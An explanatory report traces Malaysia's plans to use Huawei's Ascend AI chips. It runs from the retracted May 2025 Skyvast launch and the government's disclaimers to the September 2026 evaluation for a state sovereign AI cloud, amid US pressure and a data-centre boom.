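# Malaysia's plans to use Huawei AI chips, from the May 2025 announcement to the September 2026 evaluation

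## Malaysia, Huawei and the AI chips in question

Two Malaysian plans for a national AI system have involved Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and processors. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said in a prepared speech that Malaysia would run AI servers built on Huawei's Ascend chips "at national scale", with 3,000 units in place by 2026. The Taipei Times reported that her office retracted the remarks about Huawei a day later without explanation. The trade ministry said the project was private and had no government backing. On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was seriously evaluating Ascend chips for a state programme worth RM2 billion ($494 million), in an article Deccan Chronicle published as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said it was unclear how many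 chips Malaysia would buy.

### Accelerators, servers and clouds

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. News reports also call it a GPU or an AI chip. The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights. To produce each word of an answer, the computer multiplies its input by those weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Most multiplications within a layer are independent, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once and finish far sooner than an ordinary processor with a few dozen larger cores. Accelerators also have very fast memory close to the arithmetic units, which would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. Training adjusts the weights using a huge body of examples and takes far more computation than inference, which is a single use of the finished model.

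An AI server is a computer with several accelerators wired together so they can share a model too big for any one of them. The server in the 2025 project, the AlterMatic DT250, held eight Ascend chips, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). 3,000 chips would fill 375 of these servers.

An AI cloud puts many such servers in a data centre and adds storage and software that divides the machines among users, who reach them over a network. A ministry that uses the cloud sends its documents to the operator's data centre and gets an answer back, so the operator holds the data and chooses the accelerators for every user. Changing accelerators later is possible but tedious, because programmers have written most AI software with Nvidia's programming tools in mind, and code that depends on those tools needs rework before it runs on Huawei's chips.

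### What "sovereign AI" means in Malaysia

Governments use the phrase "sovereign AI" for AI whose computers, data and operation stay under their own country's control. Wccftech's *Malaysia becomes the first nation outside of China to deploy Huawei Ascend* quotes a 2025 Malaysian statement that Malaysians would store the data in Malaysia, manage it and use it themselves. According to TrendForce's summary, Teo said the country no longer had to rely on overseas clouds, since local teams now developed and managed everything from servers to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). This overstated the local role, since the system used Chinese accelerators and a language model from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up.

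By 2026 the emphasis had moved to secrecy and law. The data Malaysia wants to keep in the country includes highly sensitive government information and military and intelligence material, according to Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has named the US Cloud Act as an obstacle. Under that 2018 law, American authorities can compel US companies to hand over data they hold abroad, so Malaysia would not have full control over data stored in a Microsoft data centre, even one in Malaysia. Anwar told university students in April 2026, "I do not consider that law reasonable."

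According to Bloomberg, Malaysia selected Telekom Malaysia (TM), a state-linked telecoms company, as the project's main operator because of this worry. The worry is a good reason to choose a Malaysian operator but a much weaker reason to choose Huawei's chips, because a chipmaker sells hardware and does not ordinarily hold its customers' data. TM's own AI computing service currently runs on Nvidia accelerators. Defending Ascend on sovereignty grounds requires a further argument, probably about the danger of relying on a supplier whose exports Washington can stop. That argument has some force, but buying from Huawei would still leave Malaysia dependent on a foreign supplier.

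### Huawei's Ascend line

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI accelerators. The Ascend 910C is the main model for data centres and, according to Bloomberg's sources, the one Malaysia was evaluating in September 2026. A more advanced line, the Ascend 950, was then still in limited production. Huawei's accelerators trail Nvidia's by a wide margin, though industry experts told Bloomberg in 2025 that they were quite capable, particularly at running AI services rather than training models.

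The US has had sanctions on Huawei since 2019, according to *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* (Lim, 2025). American restrictions also keep the company from getting much of the foreign machinery needed to make advanced chips. US policy has hurt Huawei's production but helped its sales in China. From 2022, the US limited which AI chips Chinese companies could buy, giving those that could not legally get Nvidia's best products a reason to turn to Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025, the Taipei Times described Ascend chips as largely confined to China, where such companies bought them. Supply remained tight that year, but Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to people cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

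Huawei did not comment to Bloomberg in September 2026, so its reasons for wanting to sell chips abroad, when it has struggled to make enough for its own market, have to be inferred from its circumstances. Its Chinese customers had few alternatives, so their orders are weak evidence of how its Ascend chips would fare in open competition. A foreign government that chose Ascend when it could have bought Nvidia would be a far better advertisement, but Bloomberg knew of no government that had officially done so. Foreign users would also give programmers outside China a reason to write software for Ascend, and larger volumes would spread the cost of designing each new generation.

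Huawei's recent activity fits this reading. The company is seeking data-centre business from Southeast Asia to the Middle East and competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) notes that Huawei also offers steep discounts while a worldwide memory shortage has made computing expensive, and it ties the Malaysian business to Beijing's ambition to supply AI to the world. Exports to Malaysia need not reduce China's domestic chip supply by much. An order the size of the one Teo described in 2025 would take 0.5% of the 910C's planned 2026 output.

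### Huawei's earlier business in Malaysia

Malaysian companies were buying from Huawei well before anyone proposed AI chips. In October 2019 Maxis, one of the country's large mobile operators, signed a 5G agreement with Huawei. In 2021, however, the state-owned firm then building a single national 5G network chose Sweden's Ericsson. Huawei moved from networks into cloud computing. In October 2023 it held a cloud summit in Kuala Lumpur to pitch cloud and AI services to Malaysian enterprises, according to a company press release, PR Newswire's *MALAYSIA'S TECH ASPIRATIONS GET A BOOST WITH STRATEGIES AND SOLUTIONS* (2023).

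TM has a partnership with Huawei and uses Huawei technology in its cloud infrastructure, according to Bloomberg. This is better evidence than a summit, which shows only that a company wants customers. For TM, Ascend accelerators would be a new product from a familiar vendor. Malaysia's relationship with Huawei also continued after the embarrassment of May 2025. The Digital Insider's *Malaysia AI talent gets boost from Huawei in cloud sovereignty push* (2025) reported that in August Huawei was promising to train 30,000 Malaysian professionals, and that Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, spoke at its regional AI summit.

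### A data-centre boom with American tenants

Malaysia is buying its sovereign cloud during one of the world's fastest data-centre expansions. The industry measures capacity in megawatts, the electrical power that a site can supply to its machines. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) cites a Malaysian central bank estimate that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 22,000 households.

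The property consultancy JLL estimated Malaysia's operating data centre capacity at about 1,025 megawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast roughly 2,100 for the end of 2026, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*. These estimates are rough. In early November 2025, a manager at JLL's Malaysian office had put capacity at about 835 megawatts, according to The Star's *Malaysia on track to become one of Asia-Pacific’s largest data centre markets* (2025). Either a lot of capacity opened in the last eight weeks of the year or the two counts cover different sites. Capacity is clearly growing, however. Research reported in CoStar News' *Data centre growth most rapid across Asia Pacific* (2026) ranked Malaysia as the fastest-growing market from 2024 to 2026, with growth of 132 percent.

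Most of this is happening in Johor, the state across the water from Singapore. Johor had almost no data-centre capacity in 2020 and about 80 percent of the national total by 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by AMRO, a research body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. Singapore approved no new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they strained its land, water and power, and the investment went to Johor. JLL expects projects under construction or planned to raise Johor's capacity eightfold, to 7,000 megawatts.

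Plans on that scale call for some caution. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) told Parliament that the authorities had approved 60 data-centre projects in Peninsular Malaysia, worth RM368.39 billion, between the creation of a data-centre task force in 2025 and 1 November 2026. Only four were operating, 13 were under construction and 43 were still being planned, according to Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*.

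American companies account for much of the growth, and Bloomberg calls Malaysia an important market for Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. AsiaOne reports that Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Johor, as have China's Tencent and Alibaba. The size of the industry explains why a fairly small government contract can worry people in both capitals. The RM2 billion for the sovereign AI cloud is about 0.5% of the data-centre investment that Malaysia approved in under two years. The much larger data-centre industry depends on American investors and, for its most advanced AI work, largely on American chips. Malaysia therefore has far more to lose from a quarrel with Washington over accelerators than Nvidia does from missing the order.

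Trade gives Malaysia a less clear reason to favour either China or the United States. China was Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025 for the seventeenth year running, with trade of RM542.2 billion, according to official figures in DOSM's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. Singapore came second and the United States third, at RM365.8 billion. Trade with both China and the United States grew by about 12 percent over the year. Sim, the deputy minister at MITI, described the country's position as "friends to everyone" in The Star's *M’sia remains neutral amid global uncertainty* (2026). With this much trade on both sides, neutrality also serves Malaysia's commercial interests, and an order for accelerators is awkward because it requires choosing a supplier.

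### Who decides what

Authority over such an order is divided within the government. Anwar leads the cabinet, and the Prime Minister's Office also heads the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy across the government. Bloomberg's sources said that council officials would travel to Washington in September 2026 to discuss the Huawei question. One person familiar with conversations inside Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regarded the decision as purely commercial, though sending security officials seems inconsistent with that view.

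Two ministries share responsibility for the technology. A single ministry handled communications and digital affairs until December 2023, when Anwar split it. The Ministry of Communications, where Teo was deputy minister, kept telecoms and broadcasting. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which works under that ministry, licenses and regulates those industries. The government also gave MCMC the job of developing the sovereign AI cloud, an unusual task for a telecoms regulator. The Ministry of Digital is responsible for AI policy and for digital services within government. Its minister, Gobind, was promoting a new National Cloud Computing Policy in August 2025, so the ministry has an interest in any cloud meant for public data.

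MITI handles trade policy and export permits, and answers to Parliament for relations with the country's major trading partners. In June 2026 its minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that trade with the US had grown although the two countries' trade pact remained unratified (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). MITI also handles disputes with Washington over chips, even when another part of the government is the buyer. State governments have a say in where data centres are built and how much water and power they may use, but not in which accelerators a federal cloud uses.

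No single policy coordinates these bodies. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, a study from the Singaporean research institute ISEAS, finds that Malaysia attracted its data centres through piecemeal measures, without a fully fledged policy for the sector, and that its plans to become an "AI Nation" do not match the instruments it has to carry them out. Under this arrangement, Teo gave a speech in May 2025 announcing a national system built on Huawei's chips, although her ministry neither issued export permits nor handled trade with Washington.

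## What was announced in May 2025

The project behind Teo's speech had become public more than five weeks earlier. On 11 April 2025, Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary and a local company, Skyvast Cloud, signed a memorandum of understanding, which records an intention to work together and usually doesn't commit anyone to buy anything. News Hub Asia's *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players*, which reproduces Huawei's press release, says the two would "jointly promote" a Sovereign AI Cloud using Ascend accelerators, other Huawei servers and Huawei's cloud software. Skyvast would find customers in Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia. The release calls the project the first deployment of Ascend outside the Chinese market but gives no quantity, price or delivery date. Malaysia SME (2025) published a version datelined Kuala Lumpur, 11 April, which confirms the date.

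Gobind, the digital minister, and the governor of the Chinese region of Guangxi attended the exchange of documents. According to Twentytwo13's *Malaysia and China forge AI, cloud tech partnerships*, Gobind praised the day's six memoranda for their expected benefits to government services and digital infrastructure, among other things. Two of the six were between universities and three covered other Huawei partnerships, so his attendance is weak evidence that he had approved Skyvast's choice of accelerator. It does show that a Malaysian minister had the chance to learn of the Ascend plan well before Washington reacted to it.

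This seems to be the only plan to deploy Ascend accelerators in Malaysia that was publicly announced before September 2026. Its backers presented it twice, as a memorandum in April 2025 and as a launch in May. *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026) cites the May episode as the precedent for the later evaluation and mentions no other, though a small private installation could have escaped notice. Huawei later opened an AI laboratory in Kuala Lumpur, but TechNode Global describes it as a place for product demonstrations and training.

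### The launch on 19 May

Teo officiated at the launch of the "Strategic AI Infrastructure" on 19 May. Some reports of the event have since changed. The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025) originally included a sentence about Ascend servers and a "phased rollout of 3,000 chips by 2026", which is missing from The Vibes' site but remains in a copy on the news aggregator Newswav. *Malaysia Launches Region's First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025), from the state news agency Bernama, reports that Teo described the first deployment of "chips and servers" outside China, with an extra space before "chips". TechNave's *Malaysia launches first national AI infrastructure* describes them as Huawei chips and servers.

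Skyvast Cloud was to operate the system and sell two services aimed at government agencies, businesses and universities. With "AI-as-a-service", customers would use ready-made models and tools over a network. With "GPU-as-a-service", they would rent time on the accelerators and run their own software. Bernama listed the Prime Minister's Office, the Ministry of Communications and Universiti Teknologi Malaysia among early adopters "already onboard", without saying what they were using or whether they had paid for it.

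The ministry described the initial system as a cloud environment powered by "an" AlterMatic DT250 server with eight Ascend accelerators, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*. If "an" means a single machine, the system could run a chatbot for a modest number of users but was far too small for a national service.

Bernama also reported that the system offered 20% higher performance and 30% energy savings compared with "industry peers". Developing Telecoms attributes these figures to Teo, while Bernama gives no source for them. Neither report names a rival server or a test. If the system does 1.2 times the work on 0.7 times the energy, it does about 1.7 times as much work per unit of energy. That would be a remarkable result against Nvidia's current servers, because Huawei's accelerators still trailed Nvidia's by a wide margin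 in 2026. The peers may have been older or weaker machines, and without a named comparison the percentages are marketing claims that readers can't check.

The third company at the launch was Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing firm according to TrendForce's *Malaysia Unveils Region's First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei's Ascend*, though TechNave calls it local. Leadyo and Skyvast jointly announced the plan to install more accelerators. Leadyo's chief executive, Zhang Yifeng, told reporters that Malaysia had good relations with China, a semiconductor industry and skilled workers. *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* (w.media, 2025) preserves an early version of his answer, in which he gave these as the reasons "we, and even Huawei" had picked the country. Bernama's version has "companies like Leadyo Systems" instead.

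The language model came from DeepSeek, which would make one of its models available to Malaysia, according to Teo's prepared remarks. DeepSeek already published the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so Skyvast could have run one without the start-up's help. Hosting the model locally would benefit users by sending their questions and documents to a server in Malaysia instead of to DeepSeek's service in China.

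At the launch, Teo also witnessed the start of a "Malaysia-China Trusted Data Zone" linking Cyberjaya, a technology town near Kuala Lumpur, with a free-trade zone in Shanghai. Skyvast Data would run the Malaysian end and Shanghai International Data Port the Chinese end. Bernama described the zone's purpose as "seamless cross-border AI development", which doesn't specify what data would cross the border or under whose rules. This is a major omission because the project promised to keep Malaysian data under Malaysian control.

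The plans extended to Perlis, Malaysia's smallest state, where Skyvast wanted to build an off-grid technology park with 1.6 gigawatts of solar power, according to CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*. The Vibes reported that Teo described the data centre there as the largest of its kind in the region. At the same event, Skyvast Data's chief executive, Lim Chee Siong, said the park should be ready within two years. The solar plan is out of proportion to the computing plan, since 3,000 accelerators would draw only six megawatts even at a generous two kilowatts each, including cooling.

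### What Teo said

Bloomberg reviewed the text of Teo's speech, so she did not misspeak when she said "at national scale" and gave the figure of 3,000. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, which carries Bloomberg's story, notes that she did not specify the class of Ascend chip. Bloomberg described the units as "Huawei's primary AI offering", which would fit the 910C but does not establish that Skyvast meant to use that model.

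She also argued in her keynote that dependence on foreign infrastructure and poor access to powerful computers had held Malaysia back despite its ambition and talent. Without decisive action, she said, the country would keep consuming technology defined by others, "running on infrastructure governed by others, under laws written by others". She called the new system a "strategic national asset" and the launch "a national declaration". The news site Domino Theory quotes her defining AI sovereignty as data flowing through trusted networks "governed and protected under Malaysian law".

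Her speech had presented the project as a national response to foreign control of technology. Her answers at the press conference afterwards were narrower and dealt mostly with where the data would be stored and who would handle it. She promised that Malaysians would run the data and AI agents. She also said she was "very proud" that the deployment was the first of its kind outside China, and that she expected it to make Malaysia the leader in Southeast Asia in adopting AI.

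Teo was worried about "laws written by others" and technology "defined by others". A Malaysian operator could ease the first worry but not the second, because the project used Chinese accelerators and a Chinese model. Domino Theory objected that Nvidia's partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL also combined foreign hardware with a local partner, and that Anwar had already praised it as a step towards a sovereign cloud. By Teo's test, Skyvast's project seems no more sovereign than YTL's.

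Teo presented the project as a way to end dependence altogether. She did not argue for Huawei as a second supplier, although her complaint about "barriers to high-performance computing" could have supported that argument, because Washington had been planning to cap Malaysia's purchases of advanced American chips.

### Three thousand chips or 3,000 servers

Reports variously describe the 3,000 as chips, GPUs, servers or "units". Chips and GPUs both mean accelerators here, so the reports differ on whether Skyvast planned 3,000 accelerators or 3,000 servers with eight accelerators each, for a total of 24,000. The table applies both readings to the US$60 million that CRN Asia says the project had set aside for accelerators.

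| Reading | Servers | Accelerators | Budget per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 accelerators | 375 | 3,000 | US$20,000 |
| 3,000 servers | 3,000 | 24,000 | US$2,500 |

The evidence favours 3,000 accelerators. The Vibes wrote "3,000 chips" in its original account of the launch, and Bernama's coverage of the event reported a plan for "3,000 advanced GPUs". *Malaysia retracts Huawei AI server deployment claim*, an article by Gao and Hsiao about the retraction, gives the larger figure. That figure may have started as a misreading of Bloomberg, which quoted Teo on "AI servers at national scale" and gave the number of "units" in the next sentence, so a reader could easily take the units to be servers.

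The budget also suggests that the units were single accelerators. If they were eight-accelerator servers, Skyvast would have been paying US$20,000 for each, less than the price of one high-end Nvidia accelerator. US$20,000 for one Ascend accelerator is much more believable. However, the budget figure might cover only part of the purchase, and CRN Asia's account of the schedule is muddled. It has 500 units arriving "this year" and 2,000 "in 2025", although the launch took place in 2025. The figures of 500, 2,000 and 3,000 look like round targets rather than actual orders, since 500 accelerators would fill 62 eight-accelerator servers and half of another.

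Skyvast's planned system was "national scale" more in whom it was meant to serve than in its size. Its 3,000 accelerators would have been useful to Malaysian universities and ministries, but American companies were planning much larger projects in the country. Domino Theory cites an Oracle project that could house up to 131,000 Nvidia accelerators. Skyvast's full target was about 2% of that, before allowing for the weaker performance of Huawei's chips.

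### A national launch with private money

People understandably took this for a government project. A deputy minister launched it and presented its targets as things Malaysia would do. She called it part of a "core mandate of the Ministry of Communications" and a "policy breakthrough" that would prepare the ground for a national AI framework. The listed users included the Prime Minister's Office, and CRN Asia reported that the public and private sectors would get equal shares of the computing power. The deputy minister also said Malaysia was honoured to "co-develop" a new model of cross-border AI governance, which is how governments describe agreements with each other.

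Bernama reported that Skyvast and Leadyo had announced a roadmap to deploy 3,000 GPUs. Bloomberg reported that Teo's prepared remarks said Malaysia would deploy them, which presented a company's sales target as a national commitment. There is no sign that the government had decided to adopt the target.

Reports of the launch mention no public budget, tender or government contract, which a state project would normally have. CRN Asia describes a US$160 million investment by a consortium led by Skyvast, with the US$60 million for accelerators and US$100 million for cloud infrastructure and the data zone. That is about a third of the RM2 billion programme that the government later set up and funded itself. The April memorandum was an agreement between two companies to promote a product, so it did not commit the government to the project.

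According to the Taipei Times (2025), a Huawei representative told Bloomberg that the company had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. The statement does not explain where the eight accelerators in the launch server came from. It could still be accurate if they came through another company, perhaps Leadyo, or if Huawei had lent them for the launch.

MITI disowned the project on 21 May and said that a public-sector initiative of such significance would have to pass legal, operational and reputational checks (*Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, The Star, 2025). Teo had announced the project before any of these checks had visibly begun.

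## How the May 2025 announcement was withdrawn

The Malaysian government backed away from the Skyvast project in two slightly inconsistent steps. On 20 May 2025 Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei. On 21 May MITI said the project had never belonged to the government, but described it as involving Huawei. Around the same time, an adviser to President Trump cited the launch as a warning about Chinese technology, and Huawei denied having sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

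### The sequence from 19 to 21 May

Most of the exact times are unknown, but publication times show the latest that each event could have happened. The Vibes published a report of Teo's speech on Newswav at 12:39 p.m. on Monday 19 May. w.media reported the retraction at 9:04 p.m. on Tuesday, noting that Huawei had not immediately replied to Bloomberg. MITI had issued its statement by 5:05 p.m. on Wednesday, when The Vibes published *AI initiative not government-endorsed* (2025). Lim had confirmed the denial directly with Huawei by 7:49 p.m. that day (7:49 a.m. in Washington), when Lim's article was published.

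| Step | Malaysian time | Washington time |
|---|---|---|
| Teo's speech | Monday 19 May, by 12:39 p.m. | Monday, by 12:39 a.m. |
| Sacks's post on X | The day after the speech, hour unknown | Unknown |
| Retraction by Teo's office | Tuesday 20 May, by 9:04 p.m. | Tuesday, by 9:04 a.m. |
| Huawei's denial | Wednesday 21 May, by 7:49 p.m. | Wednesday, by 7:49 a.m. |
| MITI's statement | Wednesday 21 May, by 5:05 p.m. | Wednesday, by 5:05 a.m. |

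Huawei probably issued its denial before MITI's statement, because the Taipei Times version of Bloomberg's story includes the denial but not the statement. Newspapers carried different versions because Bloomberg kept revising the story. The copy on its legal news site, Bloomberg Law, titled *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China's AI Reach* (2025), is marked as a third update. Free Malaysia Today published an early version, in which Huawei had not yet commented. Its article places both the speech and the retraction "yesterday" but also says they came a day apart, apparently because of an editing error. Bernama's account in The Star dates the retraction to Tuesday 20 May.

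### Sacks's reaction

A local outlet, Malaysia-China Insight, first reported the project, and Bloomberg wrote that it caught the attention of the White House. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here." A "stack" is the set of layers that make up an AI system, from the data centre and its servers to the chips and the model. In the rest of the post, given in Keegan's *Huawei was slated to deliver the “full Chinese stack”*, Sacks said the administration had rescinded Biden's "Diffusion Rule" just in time and that the American stack "needs to be unleashed to compete".

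Sacks's post was about American policy. The Diffusion Rule would have limited sales of American AI chips to Malaysia and many other countries, and he argued that countries unable to buy these chips would turn to China. He did not criticise or threaten Malaysia, or mention the warning against Ascend chips that the US Commerce Department had issued a week earlier.

Malaysia was a weak example for his argument. The system Teo launched seems to have consisted of one server, and the rule, due to start on 15 May, never took effect. The prospect of its limits may still have encouraged Skyvast and Huawei to sign their memorandum in April, though no one involved has said so.

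Sacks's post probably came before the retraction. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*, citing Bloomberg, puts the post shortly before the retraction, but the copies of Bloomberg's story in Free Malaysia Today and the Taipei Times don't give the hour of either event. Teo's office withdrew the remarks when Bloomberg asked for comment, and that request is the only documented prompt for the retraction.

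### What Teo's office took back

Bloomberg reported that the office was retracting Teo's "remarks on Huawei" without explanation. Every later account relies on that report. Lim also contacted the office but got no immediate reply. The office does not seem to have published a statement, so the exact wording of the retraction is unknown.

Taken literally, the retraction covered the claim that the new system ran on Ascend servers and the promise that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product. It did not cover the DeepSeek model, the data zone linking Cyberjaya with Shanghai, or Skyvast's role as operator. Teo's descriptions of the system as a "strategic national asset" and of the launch as "a national declaration" were also not retracted for another day.

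It is less clear whether the 3,000 figure was withdrawn. Teo's office withdrew it as a promise about Huawei's chips, along with the other remarks, but it was also Skyvast and Leadyo's own target, which the office had no power to withdraw.

The office also did not say that the remarks were false. If the server did not contain Ascend chips, the simplest correction would have been to name the chips it did contain. The office did not do this, which suggests that the association with Huawei had become the problem, whether or not Teo had described the server accurately.

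### Huawei's denial and the eight accelerators

Huawei's representative said that the company had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the Malaysian government had not bought any. The second claim is consistent with everything else on record, but the first is difficult to reconcile with the launch. According to Developing Telecoms, the communications ministry had said that the cloud was running on a server with eight Huawei Ascend accelerators.

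Both could be true given Huawei's wording. For example, another company could have bought the accelerators in China and brought them to Malaysia, in which case Huawei would have sold them but not "in Malaysia". Leadyo and the builder of the AlterMatic server are obvious candidates, but no invoice, shipping record or company statement supports this explanation.

Huawei could also have lent the accelerators. In her speech, Teo commended Skyvast, Huawei and Leadyo for choosing Malaysia as the "pilot country", and a supplier might well lend equipment for a pilot in the hope of selling more later. The April memorandum would also be consistent with a loan, but no one has documented one.

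Another possibility is that the ministry was wrong about the server, but this seems unlikely. The launch report that w.media prepared before the retraction says only that the server had "eight high-end graphics processing units", without naming the manufacturer, and CRN Asia's article is equally vague. However, both articles say elsewhere that the project involved Huawei's chips. Huawei's involvement was also a large part of what made the ministry's launch newsworthy, Leadyo's chief executive had mentioned it to reporters, and the suppliers were at the event.

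Finally, Huawei's denial may have been untrue. A week after Washington's warning, both Huawei and its customers had reason to play down any foreign sale. However, there is no evidence that Huawei lied, and a true but narrowly worded statement would have served the same purpose.

A purchase through another company or a loan seems most likely, because in either case the ministry and Huawei could both be right. None of the four explanations is documented, and neither Huawei nor Skyvast appears to have said publicly where the accelerators came from. Developing Telecoms reported on Monday that the system was "powered by Huawei GPUs", but by Wednesday it was writing that the system "allegedly" used them.

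Huawei did not change or cancel its memorandum with Skyvast. The denial concerned past sales, so the two companies could keep looking for customers, and Huawei did not rule out selling Ascend chips in Malaysia later.

### MITI's statement

MITI's statement is the only step in the withdrawal whose full official text is available. MITI wrote in *AI-powered government infrastructure must go through appropriate due diligence* (2025) that the initiative "was not developed, endorsed, or coordinated by the Government of Malaysia". It added that the project was not part of an agreement between governments or a "nationally mandated technology programme". Bernama reported these points at 5:48 p.m. in *Malaysian Govt Not Involved In Skyvast-Huawei AI Initiative* (2025).

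By calling the project private, MITI effectively withdrew the claim, which Teo's office had left in place, that it was a national declaration. But MITI also named "Skyvast Corporation and Huawei Technologies" as the parties involved, restoring information the office had removed. It did not deny that the system used Ascend chips or tell Skyvast to stop using them. Its statement does not mention Teo or her ministry, and refers only to "recent media reports and public statements".

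MITI denied that the government had developed, coordinated or endorsed the project, and these three denials are not equally believable. The denial that it developed the project is the easiest to accept, since companies designed and paid for the system. The denial that it coordinated the project is more doubtful, because the Ministry of Communications described the launch as part of its own mandate and the Prime Minister's Office was on the list of early users. The denial that it endorsed the project is wrong in the ordinary sense of the word, since a deputy minister officiated at the launch and praised the project at length. MITI may have meant that the cabinet had never approved the project, which is probably true, but it did not say so.

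Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project* points out that the Ministry of Digital had also publicised the project, in an April press release that announced the memorandum between Skyvast and Huawei and named Ascend accelerators. So two ministries had promoted the plan before a third denied that the government had endorsed it.

MITI appears to have written its paragraph on export controls for several audiences. The ministry promised to comply fully with "all applicable export control laws", national security directives and "emerging guidance from global ...". The mention of emerging guidance, about eight days after Washington's warning about Ascend, looks like an assurance to the United States. But a promise to obey "applicable" laws leaves open whether an American rule applies to a Malaysian company using a Chinese chip in Malaysia. The phrase "global regulatory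 authorities" may not cover the US Commerce Department, which is a national authority. MITI also tied its promise to neutrality and to the World Trade Organisation.

In the next paragraph, MITI reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests". Lim reported that, on the same day, China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the American measures. There is no evidence that MITI was responding to the threat, but the statement's wording gave Beijing little to object to.

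MITI did not rule out a government purchase from Huawei. It wrote that the government was keen to build AI infrastructure for public services, and that any such project would need legal, operational and reputational checks. A later project using Ascend chips could pass those checks.

MITI repeated its position in Parliament after an opposition member, Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, asked about the internal review process and code of conduct for using Huawei chips in AI projects. In a written reply on 31 July 2025, MITI said that it was not involved in any AI project using the chips and that private companies' choices of AI technology were "not subject to government control", according to Bernama's *Huawei AI Chip Project A Private Sector Initiative, Not Govt Backed*. The reply, as Bernama reported it, did not describe such a review. It did confirm that MITI considered Skyvast free to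 use Ascend.

By November the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, was presenting access to both American and Chinese chips as policy. In another written reply, he described a "neutral and inclusive" approach intended to let Malaysian industry benefit from chips such as Nvidia's and Huawei's Ascend, according to The Star's *Malaysia's neutral strategy enhances access to global AI chips, says Zafrul* (2025). The question had named both products, but Zafrul could still have avoided mentioning Ascend, as MITI had in May. He also said that national cybersecurity agencies would assess the risks of products before their use in critical systems, which is more specific than the "due diligence" of the May statement.

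### The private rebuke from Washington

In a September 2026 article in Deccan Chronicle, Bloomberg reported that the US had also "privately lambasted" Malaysia in 2025 over a similar issue, and then recounted Teo's announcement. Bloomberg does not say who delivered the rebuke, who received it or when. The article as a whole relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but Bloomberg doesn't attribute this claim to a particular source. Neither government has confirmed it on the record.

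If American officials complained before Teo's office withdrew her remarks, their rebuke may have caused the retraction. A rebuke after that could at most have influenced MITI's statement or later conduct. Either order was possible. Between the first report of the speech and the first report of the retraction, officials in Washington had all of Monday's working day, and the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur had Monday afternoon and most of Tuesday.

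Bloomberg's sources said some Trump officials took Malaysia's quick retreat as evidence that the warning against Ascend was an effective deterrent. That reading is fairly generous, and those officials had an interest in the policy's success. If Huawei's denial was accurate, the Malaysian government had not bought any chips, so officials withdrew a speech rather than cancelling an order. Malaysia was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs at the time, which would have given it a reason to retreat even if the Commerce Department had never mentioned Ascend.

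### Why the government reversed itself

No Malaysian official has publicly explained the retraction. MITI came closest in its July reply, when it said it was clarifying the project's status to prevent misinformation and to address "sensitivities surrounding current geopolitical issues". The first reason implies that people had misunderstood a private project, and the second implies concern about the reaction abroad.

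The announcement needed correcting, because Teo had presented a private company's plan as a national commitment. But on Tuesday Teo's office withdrew "Huawei" and kept "national", the opposite of what correcting that exaggeration would have required. The exaggeration can explain MITI's statement on Wednesday, but not Tuesday's withdrawal.

The speech came about because ministries coordinated poorly. There is no sign that MITI had approved Teo's text. If it had, someone would probably have noticed that she was about to praise Ascend within a week of an American warning against it. The two corrections were also badly coordinated. One office removed Huawei from the account, and a ministry put it back the next day.

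Even so, the foreign reaction, rather than the poor coordination itself, made the project embarrassing. The best evidence is that the Ministry of Digital named Ascend in its April press release, before the American warning, and no other part of the government appears to have objected in the following weeks. Teo's speech came after the warning.

Malaysia had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with the US. Developing Telecoms noted that the US had imposed a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods in April and temporarily cut it to 10% while the two countries negotiated. Domino Theory reports that the talks had officially begun on 6 May and also covered chip export controls, and that a Malaysian delegation was in Washington the week after the launch. Analysts it cites attributed the reversal to the White House's attention. Anwar insisted that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent", but a week later he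 also stressed that the US was the country's "number one" investor, according to Fortune (2025).

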